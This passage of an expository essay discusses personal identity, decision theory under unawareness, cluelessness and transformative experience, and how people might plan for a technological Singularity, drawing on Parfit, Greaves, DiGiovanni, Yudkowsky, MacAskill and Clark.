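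Philosophers have argued about such cases since at least 1785, when the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid described a general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer. The officer remembered being flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard, but the general has forgotten the flogging. If being the same person required remembering, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general wouldn't be the boy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished direct links between two stages of a life from the chain those links form. The general has few direct links to the boy but belongs to the same chain. Parfit thought both matter, and that direct links come in degrees.

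The distinction clarifies what Lorrey and Vinge disagreed about. Suppose the uploaded novelist who improves herself in a hundred steps keeps 99% of her memories and character at each step. The chain never breaks, but if the losses compound, only about 37% of the original is left at the end (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If she keeps 95% at each step, less than 1% is left. Someone who cares about the chain will agree with Lorrey that the novelist has travelled a long way and can still see a horizon ahead of her, while someone who cares about direct links may agree with Vinge that she is gone and someone else has taken her place.

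This affects Level Five too. A shock level describes a person, and Yudkowsky's advice to writers assumes that a reader can become comfortable with new ideas and remain the same person. If Vinge is right, nobody who finds Level Five inconceivable will ever come to find it ordinary. Only a successor will, and that successor may never have been shocked by it.

### Six singularities and counting

Orion's Arm, a collaborative science-fiction project set thousands of years in the future, extends the idea of an inconceivable level into a series. In its fictional history, the Singularity that Vinge predicted is the first of several. The project's *Singularity Levels*, first published in 2001, ranks minds from S1 to S6. Each step up requires new forms of thought as well as better hardware, and its results are "completely inconceivable, even unpredictable" to minds on the levels below. Some inhabitants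 of the setting believe that the series goes on indefinitely, but S7 and above are hypothetical, and the page says that past S6 "things quickly become metaphysical".

| Level | What its minds are like | What they can make |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Think thousands of times faster than ordinary people; often human-sized | Solutions to problems that no ordinary mind can solve |
| S3 | Usually need hardware the size of a moon | Crude wormholes |
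| S4 | Mostly spread over several moon-sized or Jupiter-sized brains | Advanced wormholes; drives that need no propellant |
| S5 | Several Jupiter-sized brains, with some larger structures | Advanced versions of those drives; sealed artificial universes |
| S6 | Thousands of Jupiter-sized brains and larger structures | Highly advanced versions of those drives; artificial universes that others can enter |

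The project's writers faced Campbell's old objection to Vinge, that nobody can write the superhuman character, and the right-hand column suggests that it still holds. They needed something to put at each level, and everything they put there is conceivable because readers have to follow it. By S6 they distinguish inconceivable minds by how advanced their engines are. The scale ranks size and engineering, and it names the new forms of thought without describing them.

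The setting carefully distinguishes, though, between knowing that a higher mind exists and knowing what it is. Nobody can find out the exact level of a mind above their own, and people must take much of the information on faith from higher beings, who tend not to answer questions. But ordinary scientists can study these minds' physical bodies and some of their abilities. Some people travel to watch the gods at work, much as birdwatchers travel to see birds, though they don't understand most of what they see.

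The scale also allows fractions, such as 1.1 and 1.2, which makes the gaps between whole levels harder to believe in. If a mind at 1.1 can understand one at 1.2, and so on up to 2.0, an explanation might be passed down from 2.0, losing something at each step. For each whole level to be completely inconceivable to the one below, the explanation must fail at some step, and the page doesn't identify which one.

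Other entries deal with the questions that divided Lorrey and Vinge. A mind that moves up a level can buy modifications that preserve its earlier goals, which suggests that the writers expected it to lose them otherwise. Another entry covers "scale anxiety", the fear people feel when they meet something of a much higher grade. Scale anxiety is closely related to future shock, but it has its own entry because the S levels rank minds by what they can do, regardless of how calmly people react to them.

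## Can anyone plan for a future they cannot imagine?

Nobody can be calm or shocked about a future that nobody can imagine, but people may still have to make decisions that depend on what it would be like. For example, according to the event horizon claim, a government deciding whether to fund or forbid research into ultraintelligent machines can foresee nothing useful about the future in which they are built.

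The standard theory of rational choice requires a list of possible outcomes, with a probability and a value for each. You multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add up the results to get the expected value of an action, and choose the action with the highest expected value. Suppose a farmer's harvest is worth $100,000 and hail has a 10% chance of destroying it. Her expected return is $90,000. Full insurance costing $12,000 would leave her with $88,000 whatever the weather, so if she cares only about her expected return, she should not buy it.

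A farmer can't include locusts in her calculation if she has never heard of them. She also can't finish it without knowing how much she values a harvest or how often it hails. Someone planning for a world after the Singularity may not know what could happen, how much they would value each outcome, or how likely each one is.

### Outcomes missing from the list

In decision theory, *unawareness* means that an agent's list of possible outcomes is incomplete. This differs from thinking an outcome unlikely. A farmer who has never heard of locusts cannot assign them any probability, even a low one.

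People normally revise probabilities by conditioning, which means removing the possibilities that new evidence rules out and scaling up the rest so they total 1. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) describes this as the standard approach when everyone is aware of every possibility. But conditioning can only remove outcomes, and if the outcomes on your list already have a total probability of 1, no probability is left for a new one. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) concludes that orthodox Bayesianism has no way to handle a completely new possibility.

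In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism. When a person thinks of something new, she should keep the relative probabilities of everything she had already considered. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) expresses the rule as a formula:

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

Here E and F are any two events she already knew about, π₀ is her probability before she became aware of the new one, and π₁ is her probability afterwards.

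Suppose a forecaster thinks that after the Singularity either many machines will compete (probability 0.6) or a single machine will control everything (probability 0.4). She then reads Vinge's idea that machine processes might merge and divide so freely that nobody could count them, and gives this a probability of 0.2. The old outcomes must now share the remaining 0.8, so she multiplies their probabilities by 0.8 and gets 0.48 and 0.32. Many machines are still 1.5 times as likely as one. If she later ruled out the new possibility, ordinary conditioning would return the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, which is why the method is called "reverse".

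The rule doesn't specify how to arrive at the 0.2. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) points out that the rule leaves the new distribution partly undetermined, and adds an assumption to narrow it down.

A forecaster might include a catch-all entry for "something I have not thought of". According to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), Karni and Vierø extended their approach in 2017 to people who know that they are unaware of something. In some cases, forecasters can estimate the probability of the catch-all. In 1953 I. J. Good, who later defined the ultraintelligent machine, published a formula for this based on an idea of Turing's. If a naturalist has caught 200 butterflies, and ten of them are the only specimens of their species in the collection, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species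 is about 10 in 200, or 5%. This works because the next butterfly comes from the same meadow as the others. A Singularity would happen once, so forecasters have no comparable sample to use in the formula.

Even a well-judged probability for the catch-all wouldn't be enough to plan with, because the forecaster also needs to know how good or bad the outcomes in it would be. They might include paradise, extinction, or something that is neither.

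The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson questioned the rule about ratios in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. According to a Stockholm University notice for a talk on their joint work, they think the rule is "not generally fitting" and the arguments for it aren't compelling. They defend a narrower principle, roughly that the ratio should stay the same when the new idea has no bearing on the old comparison.

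A new idea could change the relative likelihood of the old possibilities. Once the forecaster realises that machines can merge, she may suspect that many competing machines would eventually combine into one. A single machine then becomes more likely relative to many, so the ratio of 0.48 to 0.32 is wrong. She might even decide that a lasting world of separate machines was never possible. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the original result to allow for discoveries that rule out old possibilities in this way.

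The philosopher Anna Mahtani found a case in which the rule can't sensibly be followed. You are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there, and you hear singing in the shower. You assign a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, you also assign 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. The rule requires "Bob" and "a tenant" to remain equally likely, so the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero, even though you have just recognised that he might exist. Roussos concludes that a person must work out how her old ideas fit into the new picture before she assigns probabilities.

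It also matters who supplies the new idea. *Dynamic Awareness* holds that disclosure can expand a person's awareness as well as inform her, and *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) mentions the worry that someone may bring up a possibility for strategic reasons. Yudkowsky's advice on future shock was partly about which possibilities to mention to whom. A reader who has just learned about Jupiter brains from a recruiter has reason to remember that the recruiter chose that example.

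### Lives nobody can value

*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* also notes that these models assume becoming aware of more does not change people's attitudes to risk. The American philosopher L. A. Paul described choices that might change much more than that.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul asks her readers to imagine a chance to become a vampire. The change is painless and permanent. Your friends have all done it and love it, but they say that a human can't understand what it is like. Her argument runs roughly like this:

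1. In choosing how to live, you compare what the possible lives would be like for you.
2. You can't know what some lives would be like for you until you live them.
3. Therefore you can't give those lives a value in advance.
4. Therefore you can't choose them, or reject them, by the standard method.

Paul thinks having a first child is a real example. Such an experience teaches you something you couldn't learn any other way, as tasting a new fruit does, and it also changes what you care about. Becoming posthuman would presumably do both to a much greater degree.

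Several philosophers replied that people can rely on testimony. They argued that you can decide whether to have a child without knowing what parenthood is like, if you can find out how it turned out for thousands of people similar to you. Paul answered that averages may not apply to you, and that someone who just follows the statistics is no longer making the choice from her own point of view. Testimony is also harder to use when the experience changes people's preferences. Suppose 95% of vampires are glad they converted, and 95% of humans who refused are glad they stayed human. Both groups like the life they have, which doesn't help anyone who has yet to choose. The first person to become posthuman will also have no testimony to rely on.

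Another reply rejects step 1. You might refuse to become a vampire because vampires drink blood, however pleasant they find it. This is the most useful reply for planning, because many things people want from the future don't depend on what a posthuman life feels like. A parent can want her children not to die in a war between machines even if she can't imagine the machines' experiences.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggested treating your future values as uncertain and assigning probabilities to them. For example, you might think there is a 30% chance that posthuman life would be worth 20 to you and a 70% chance that it would be worth −5. Its expected value is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.5, so you should turn it down if your present life is worth 4. The standard method works again, but only if you can assign the probabilities. People considering parenthood can base them on the experiences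 of other parents, but nobody yet has a comparable basis for judging posthuman life.

Pettigrew also proposed giving some weight to the values of your past, present and future selves. If your present self would rate posthuman life at 2 and your later self would rate it at 9, equal weights give 5.5, and you should accept. Putting three-quarters of the weight on your present self gives 3.75, and you should refuse. If Vinge was right that you wouldn't survive such a large change, the later self is somebody else, and it is unclear why her satisfaction should count as a benefit to you.

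Paul proposed that people may choose a transformative experience for the sake of revelation, to discover who they will become. That seems reasonable for one person deciding whether to become a vampire, but creating ultraintelligence would affect everybody, including people with no wish to find out. The economist Schipper (2025) thinks that transformative experiences and ideas may also require a different rule for revising beliefs. In his model, a person who becomes aware of something new may drop her old probabilities and adopt a set she had trusted less.

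### Effects that nobody can foresee

James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) argues against consequentialism, the view that actions are right or wrong because of their consequences. Lenman, a philosopher, imagined a bandit in southern Germany who spares a pregnant woman about a century before the birth of Christ, and whose victim turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman*, his argument is that actions that affect which people will exist usually have massive effects that nobody can trace. Many important actions and a great many trivial ones are of this kind, so the effects we can foresee are "a drop in the ocean".

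In *Cluelessness*, Greaves rejects the reply that distant effects fade like ripples on a pond. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a different child that night. Everything that child and its descendants do is then an effect of your stopping.

The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out exactly. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which someone repeatedly steps left or right at random and tends to end up farther from the start as the number of steps grows. If helping the old lady has 10,000 later effects, each as large as the benefit to her and equally likely to be good or bad, they will add up to a net good or net harm that averages about 80 times that benefit. You therefore can't be much more than 50% confident that helping her made the world better in the end.

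But Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping leads to him. The two stories cancel when you calculate expected value, so you can decide based on the effects you foresee. This requires giving the two stories equal probabilities, but which possibilities get equal probabilities depends on how a forecaster divides them up. Greaves replies that equal probabilities can fail as a universal rule and still be right in a case with such an obvious symmetry. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum that borrows Lenman's title, also argues that high stakes we can't see don't change ordinary expected-value verdicts. It adds that what matters is a separate question from whether we can reliably track it.

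Greaves was more worried about what she called complex cluelessness, where we have some reason to think the unforeseen effects of one action will tend to be much better than those of another, some reason to think they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population for generations, and reasonable people disagree about whether a larger population would be good. The arguments on each side aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out.

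Ultraintelligence is a clear example of complex cluelessness. In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted it to come early, before anyone could fight a war with molecular machines. But if it came later, people would have more time to make the machine safe. Suppose speeding it up is worth 10 if the war is the greater danger and −10 if the machine is. If *p* is the probability that the war is the greater danger, the expected value of speeding it up is 20*p* − 10. For someone whose evidence supports any *p* between 0.3 and 0.7, that value could be anywhere between −4 and 4.

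Greaves explored the idea that a rational person in this position should keep the whole range of probabilities rather than settle on one. That person then needs a rule for choosing what to do. On a liberal rule, an action is permissible unless another is better for every probability in the range, so both speeding up and slowing down are allowed. On a restrictive rule, an action is permissible only if no other is better for even one probability in the range, so neither is allowed. She admitted that a sceptic might be right to tell people to pick a probability and act on it, but a person who does so may well feel that the choice of probability alone determined the decision.

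### The unawareness debate

Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with the time and money they have, so cluelessness is a serious problem for them. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a series of posts that unawareness makes it much worse. A simplified version of his argument goes like this:

1. To prefer one action for the good of everyone, everywhere and at all times, you need grounds to expect its total consequences to be better.
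2. You have no such grounds if your picture of the consequences is so coarse that either action could come out ahead, depending on how you arbitrarily fill in the details.
3. Our picture of every action's total consequences is that coarse, partly because many of them have never occurred to us.
4. Therefore nobody has grounds to prefer any action for the good of everyone.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, replaced expected value with an "unawareness-inclusive" version, which gives a range instead of a single number. He concluded that we can't use these ranges to say one strategy is better than another.

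A common answer is that the consequences we haven't thought of cancel out, since we don't know which way they point. DiGiovanni objected that they stop canceling out as soon as somebody discovers a new consideration. This objection is weak by itself, because the odds on a coin also stop being even once it lands, and 50% was still the right probability before the toss. His better point is about how people discover considerations. They tend to come up with the ones they find interesting, for example, so the ones they have missed may differ systematically from the ones they have found. Nobody knows how to correct for this, and assuming that the correction is exactly zero is also a guess.

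*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that DiGiovanni concludes too quickly that a difficult question is unanswerable. Saying that nobody could form a reasonable expectation, however carefully they investigated, is itself a strong claim about what people can know. In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, West (2026) suggests that people are often unaware of a consequence because they haven't had time to work out what follows from facts they already know. If so, thinking longer can reduce their unawareness. This seems right about a busy charity director, but someone who lacks the concepts for a consequence, like Finney's ant, would make no progress by thinking for another year.

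West's essay was among 76 entries in a competition to criticise DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, reported that the judges, who included DiGiovanni, awarded first place to Elliott Thornley. An example with invented numbers makes Thornley's argument easier to follow. In it, the future may turn out in one of two ways, and any probability between 0.2 and 0.8 is reasonable for each.

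| Action | Value if the future goes one way | Value if it goes the other way |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 on average | 5 on average |

Neither A nor B alone beats C for every reasonable probability, because each could have an expected value as low as 2. But choosing between them by tossing a coin has an expected value of 5 whatever the probability is, so it is always better than C. Someone who is clueless about A and B can therefore still have good grounds to rule out C. Jesse Clifton, another judge, liked the argument but doubted that it would offer much guidance, because an action that looks best on one set of probabilities may look terrible on another.

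Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed degrees of preference. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If one plan is worth between −2 and 10 and another between 0 and 4, the midpoints are 4 and 2, and the result is 2 / (6 + 2) = 0.25, a mild preference for the riskier plan. Clifton objected that the edges of such ranges are too blurred for anyone to do the calculation. The other essay in second place recommended considering the effects on each person separately and ignoring people for whom the effects are unclear. DiGiovanni was sympathetic, but pointed out that donating to the Against Malaria Foundation seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

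The judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because none of the essays had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni doesn't think his argument makes every choice meaningless, since a person can still have reasons to be honest, to be kind and to look after her family. In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025) he proposed a similar response, which is roughly to set aside moral standards that give no verdict and act on those that do.

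### Three ways to plan without a forecast

People who can't foresee an outcome often recommend keeping options open. The advantage of being able to choose later, when you know more, is called option value. A worked case shows how it might help. A fixed plan yields 10 if the future is one that the planners foresaw and 0 if it isn't. A flexible plan yields 8 in a foreseen future, because flexibility costs something, and 5 in an unforeseen one. If *p* is the probability of an unforeseen future, the expected values are:

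Fixed plan: 10(1 − *p*)

Flexible plan: 8(1 − *p*) + 5*p*

The flexible plan is better when 7*p* is greater than 2, which means *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%. Anyone who thinks ultraintelligence has at least a one in three chance of leading somewhere unforeseen should apparently choose flexibility.

But the planners assumed that the flexible plan would be worth 5 in an unforeseen future and the fixed plan 0. If the flexible plan is worth *d* more than the fixed plan in such a future, the threshold is 2 / (2 + *d*), which changes a lot with *d*.

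| Flexible plan in unforeseen futures | Fixed plan in unforeseen futures | Flexible plan wins when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 4% |
| 5 | 0 | 29% |
| 1 | 0 | 67% |
| 5 | 5 | Never |
| 0 | 5 | Never |

Each of these numbers is an average over futures that nobody has described. Defending the 5 or the 0 requires foreseeing something useful about those futures, so someone who accepts the event horizon claim cannot justify either number.

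History gives some support for a positive *d*. An English nobleman around 1400 who wanted to benefit later generations might have endowed a chantry, which paid priests to sing masses for his soul. Parliament abolished the chantries in 1547 and took their property. He might instead have endowed an Oxford college, whose fellows could study and teach whatever later seemed worth knowing. Several colleges from that period still exist. But monasteries also had land, money and educated people, and Henry VIII dissolved them. It is also easier to think of flexible institutions that lasted than of those that vanished. And in each of these futures, the people in charge were humans who understood what a college was. Savings keep options open only if somebody will honour them, and a machine that doesn't care about property may not.

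Flexibility can also be impossible. If rival projects are racing to build the first ultraintelligent machine, a country that waits may lose the option it was trying to preserve. Yudkowsky had this kind of fear about molecular war.

Another approach is to look for a policy that works tolerably well in many futures instead of very well in one. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for this in the early 2000s. They use a computer to generate thousands of scenarios, test a policy in each, see where it fails and revise it. This avoids planning for a single most likely future, a habit de Blanc criticised. For example, a city might choose a sea wall that it can raise later over one built for the best estimate of the sea level in 2100. But all the scenarios come from a model that somebody wrote, so a policy can pass thousands of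 tests and still fail in a situation the model has no variable for. Passing so many tests may also make the policy's designers overconfident.

Planners may do better to improve the process by which people will make later decisions. The framers of the United States Constitution couldn't have imagined radio or the internet, but they included a procedure for amending it, which Americans have since used 27 times. They didn't need to know what the amendments would be about, though they did need to assume that later generations would follow the procedure and use it reasonably well. They also barred some amendments, including any made before 1808 to stop the import of slaves, so a procedure can preserve its designers' mistakes as well as correct them.

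People could apply the same approach to an ultraintelligent machine by making it part of the process. It would understand more than any human committee, so people could leave it the questions about a future they cannot imagine. The outcome would then depend on whether the machine's goals would lead it to answer those questions in a way that was good for people.

### Yudkowsky's three policies

Yudkowsky's first policy was to hand over the decision without that safeguard. The page on which he declared minds beyond the human to be utterly incomprehensible also contained what Yudkowsky called the "Interim Meaning of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" It was interim because he expected greater minds to find the real one. The reasoning seems to have been something like this:

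1. Humans don't know what ultimately matters, if anything does.
2. Smarter minds would be more likely to find out, and would act on what they found.
3. Therefore, whatever ultimately matters, people should create smarter minds as soon as possible.

This avoids the need to imagine the future. The planner can leave every outcome in the catch-all and still value it highly, because a wiser mind will have chosen what is in it. But step 2 is a prediction about minds he had called incomprehensible, and without it he had no more reason to hurry towards them than to avoid them.

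By 2000 he was arguing, in *The Singularitarian Principles*, that people's beliefs about the Singularity should not "make such a large difference" to what they do. One person might expect only very fast economic growth that would end poverty. Another might expect machines to turn the planet into computers and give every human a private paradise. A third might accept the event horizon claim and refuse to predict anything. He thought all three should probably divide their efforts in about the same way.

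That is true if every version of the Singularity is good and the only question is how soon it comes. If some versions are terrible, and work done beforehand can make them less likely, then a person's beliefs about them should matter a great deal. *The Singularitarian Principles* mentions a version in which superintelligences have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and break people up "into spare atoms". At the time, Yudkowsky was willing to consider that the superintelligences might be right. He recalled once being sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical. He still thought this was "probably true", but no longer knew whether it would involve kindness. He admitted that the invention of "Friendly AI", his name for AI designed to have good goals, had made things "a bit more complicated".

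Designing those goals became his second policy. In 2004 he proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which a machine would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Like a procedure for amendments, this leaves the outcome open. But the designers must still get the procedure right, and people's wishes might not agree even after extrapolation.

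His third policy, in his 2025 book with Soares, was that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Over three decades he had gone from rushing towards it, to designing it carefully, to trying to stop it. He never claimed he could picture the result in detail. His policy changed because he had once thought a mind much smarter than ours was likely to be good for us even if nobody managed to make it so, and he came to think this extremely unlikely. That judgment mattered far more to the decision about whether to hurry than whether anyone could imagine what the machine would do.

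### Plans from 2025 and 2026

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the Oxford research organisation Forethought argued that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress within a few years. At ten times the normal pace, for example, the six years between Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs and the destruction of Hiroshima would shrink to about seven months. They expected a rapid series of important decisions that would be hard to reverse, about new weapons of mass destruction, dictators who no longer needed human soldiers or officials, the ownership of resources in space, and the treatment of digital minds.

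A natural response is to build a safe AI first and let it deal with the rest, which was more or less Yudkowsky's second policy. MacAskill and Moorhouse replied that some decisions will come too early for this. A small group could seize power with AI well short of superhuman, and whoever claims the resources of space first may be impossible to dislodge. They therefore wanted people to start immediately on work such as preventing extreme concentrations of power and building tools to help groups make better decisions.

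This plan requires the planners to know roughly which decisions will arise, in what order, and which of them people won't be able to undo, but not how the decisions will turn out. They identified most of these decisions by extending existing human conflicts over weapons, territory and rights. The plan is therefore strongest for the period when people are still in charge and offers less for what comes after.

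Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was bolder about dates in a lecture at Oxford in May 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). He asked how to get his mind right "with living through the singularity". He predicted that a team of humans and AI would make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by April 2027, and that companies run entirely by AI would have revenues of tens of millions of dollars by November 2027. He also expected two-legged robots to be doing useful work alongside tradespeople by April 2028, and AI systems to be able to design their own successors without human help by December 2028.

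Clark based these predictions on the past few years of AI progress, and assumed that performance would keep improving fairly predictably as companies spent more on computing and data. This is close to the school that Yudkowsky called Accelerating Change. Clark's last date is also the point at which Good expected the intelligence explosion to begin, and Vinge's wall would come just after it. Clark said that anything he might predict beyond that date "would sound truly crazy". He still suggested several possibilities, without dates, including a machine economy that separates from the human one and a world in which ten years of change take one. All of them are easy enough to describe, so he seems to have found this future harder to predict than to imagine.

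He advised people to "explore the future" by using AI and deciding what it should be for, instead of dismissing it. Societies could, for instance, reserve scarce computing power for scientific research that the market would neglect. He thought a slower pace would probably be good if the world could arrange it, but he didn't expect it to. As a founder of an AI company, he has an obvious interest in persuading people that AI is important and that they should use it.

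Clark compared people who ignore AI with the governments that acted too late when COVID cases were growing exponentially. The comparison fairly warns against waiting for certainty. Epidemiologists in early 2020, however, knew that twice as many infections would mean roughly twice as many people in hospital a week or two later, but nobody has a similar rule for how a society changes when its machines become twice as capable.

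The dates at least let people check Clark's method, which they couldn't do with Vinge's claim of a "completely unknowable" future. Clark expected that by November 2026, the earliest date, AI would be good enough at biology to matter both for science and for the spread of biological weapons. If that prediction and the ones for 2027 turn out to be wrong, people will have less reason to believe the one for December 2028. If they all come true, people will have good reason to trust the trend for as long as humans are designing the machines, which Clark's forecast implies would be about two more years.
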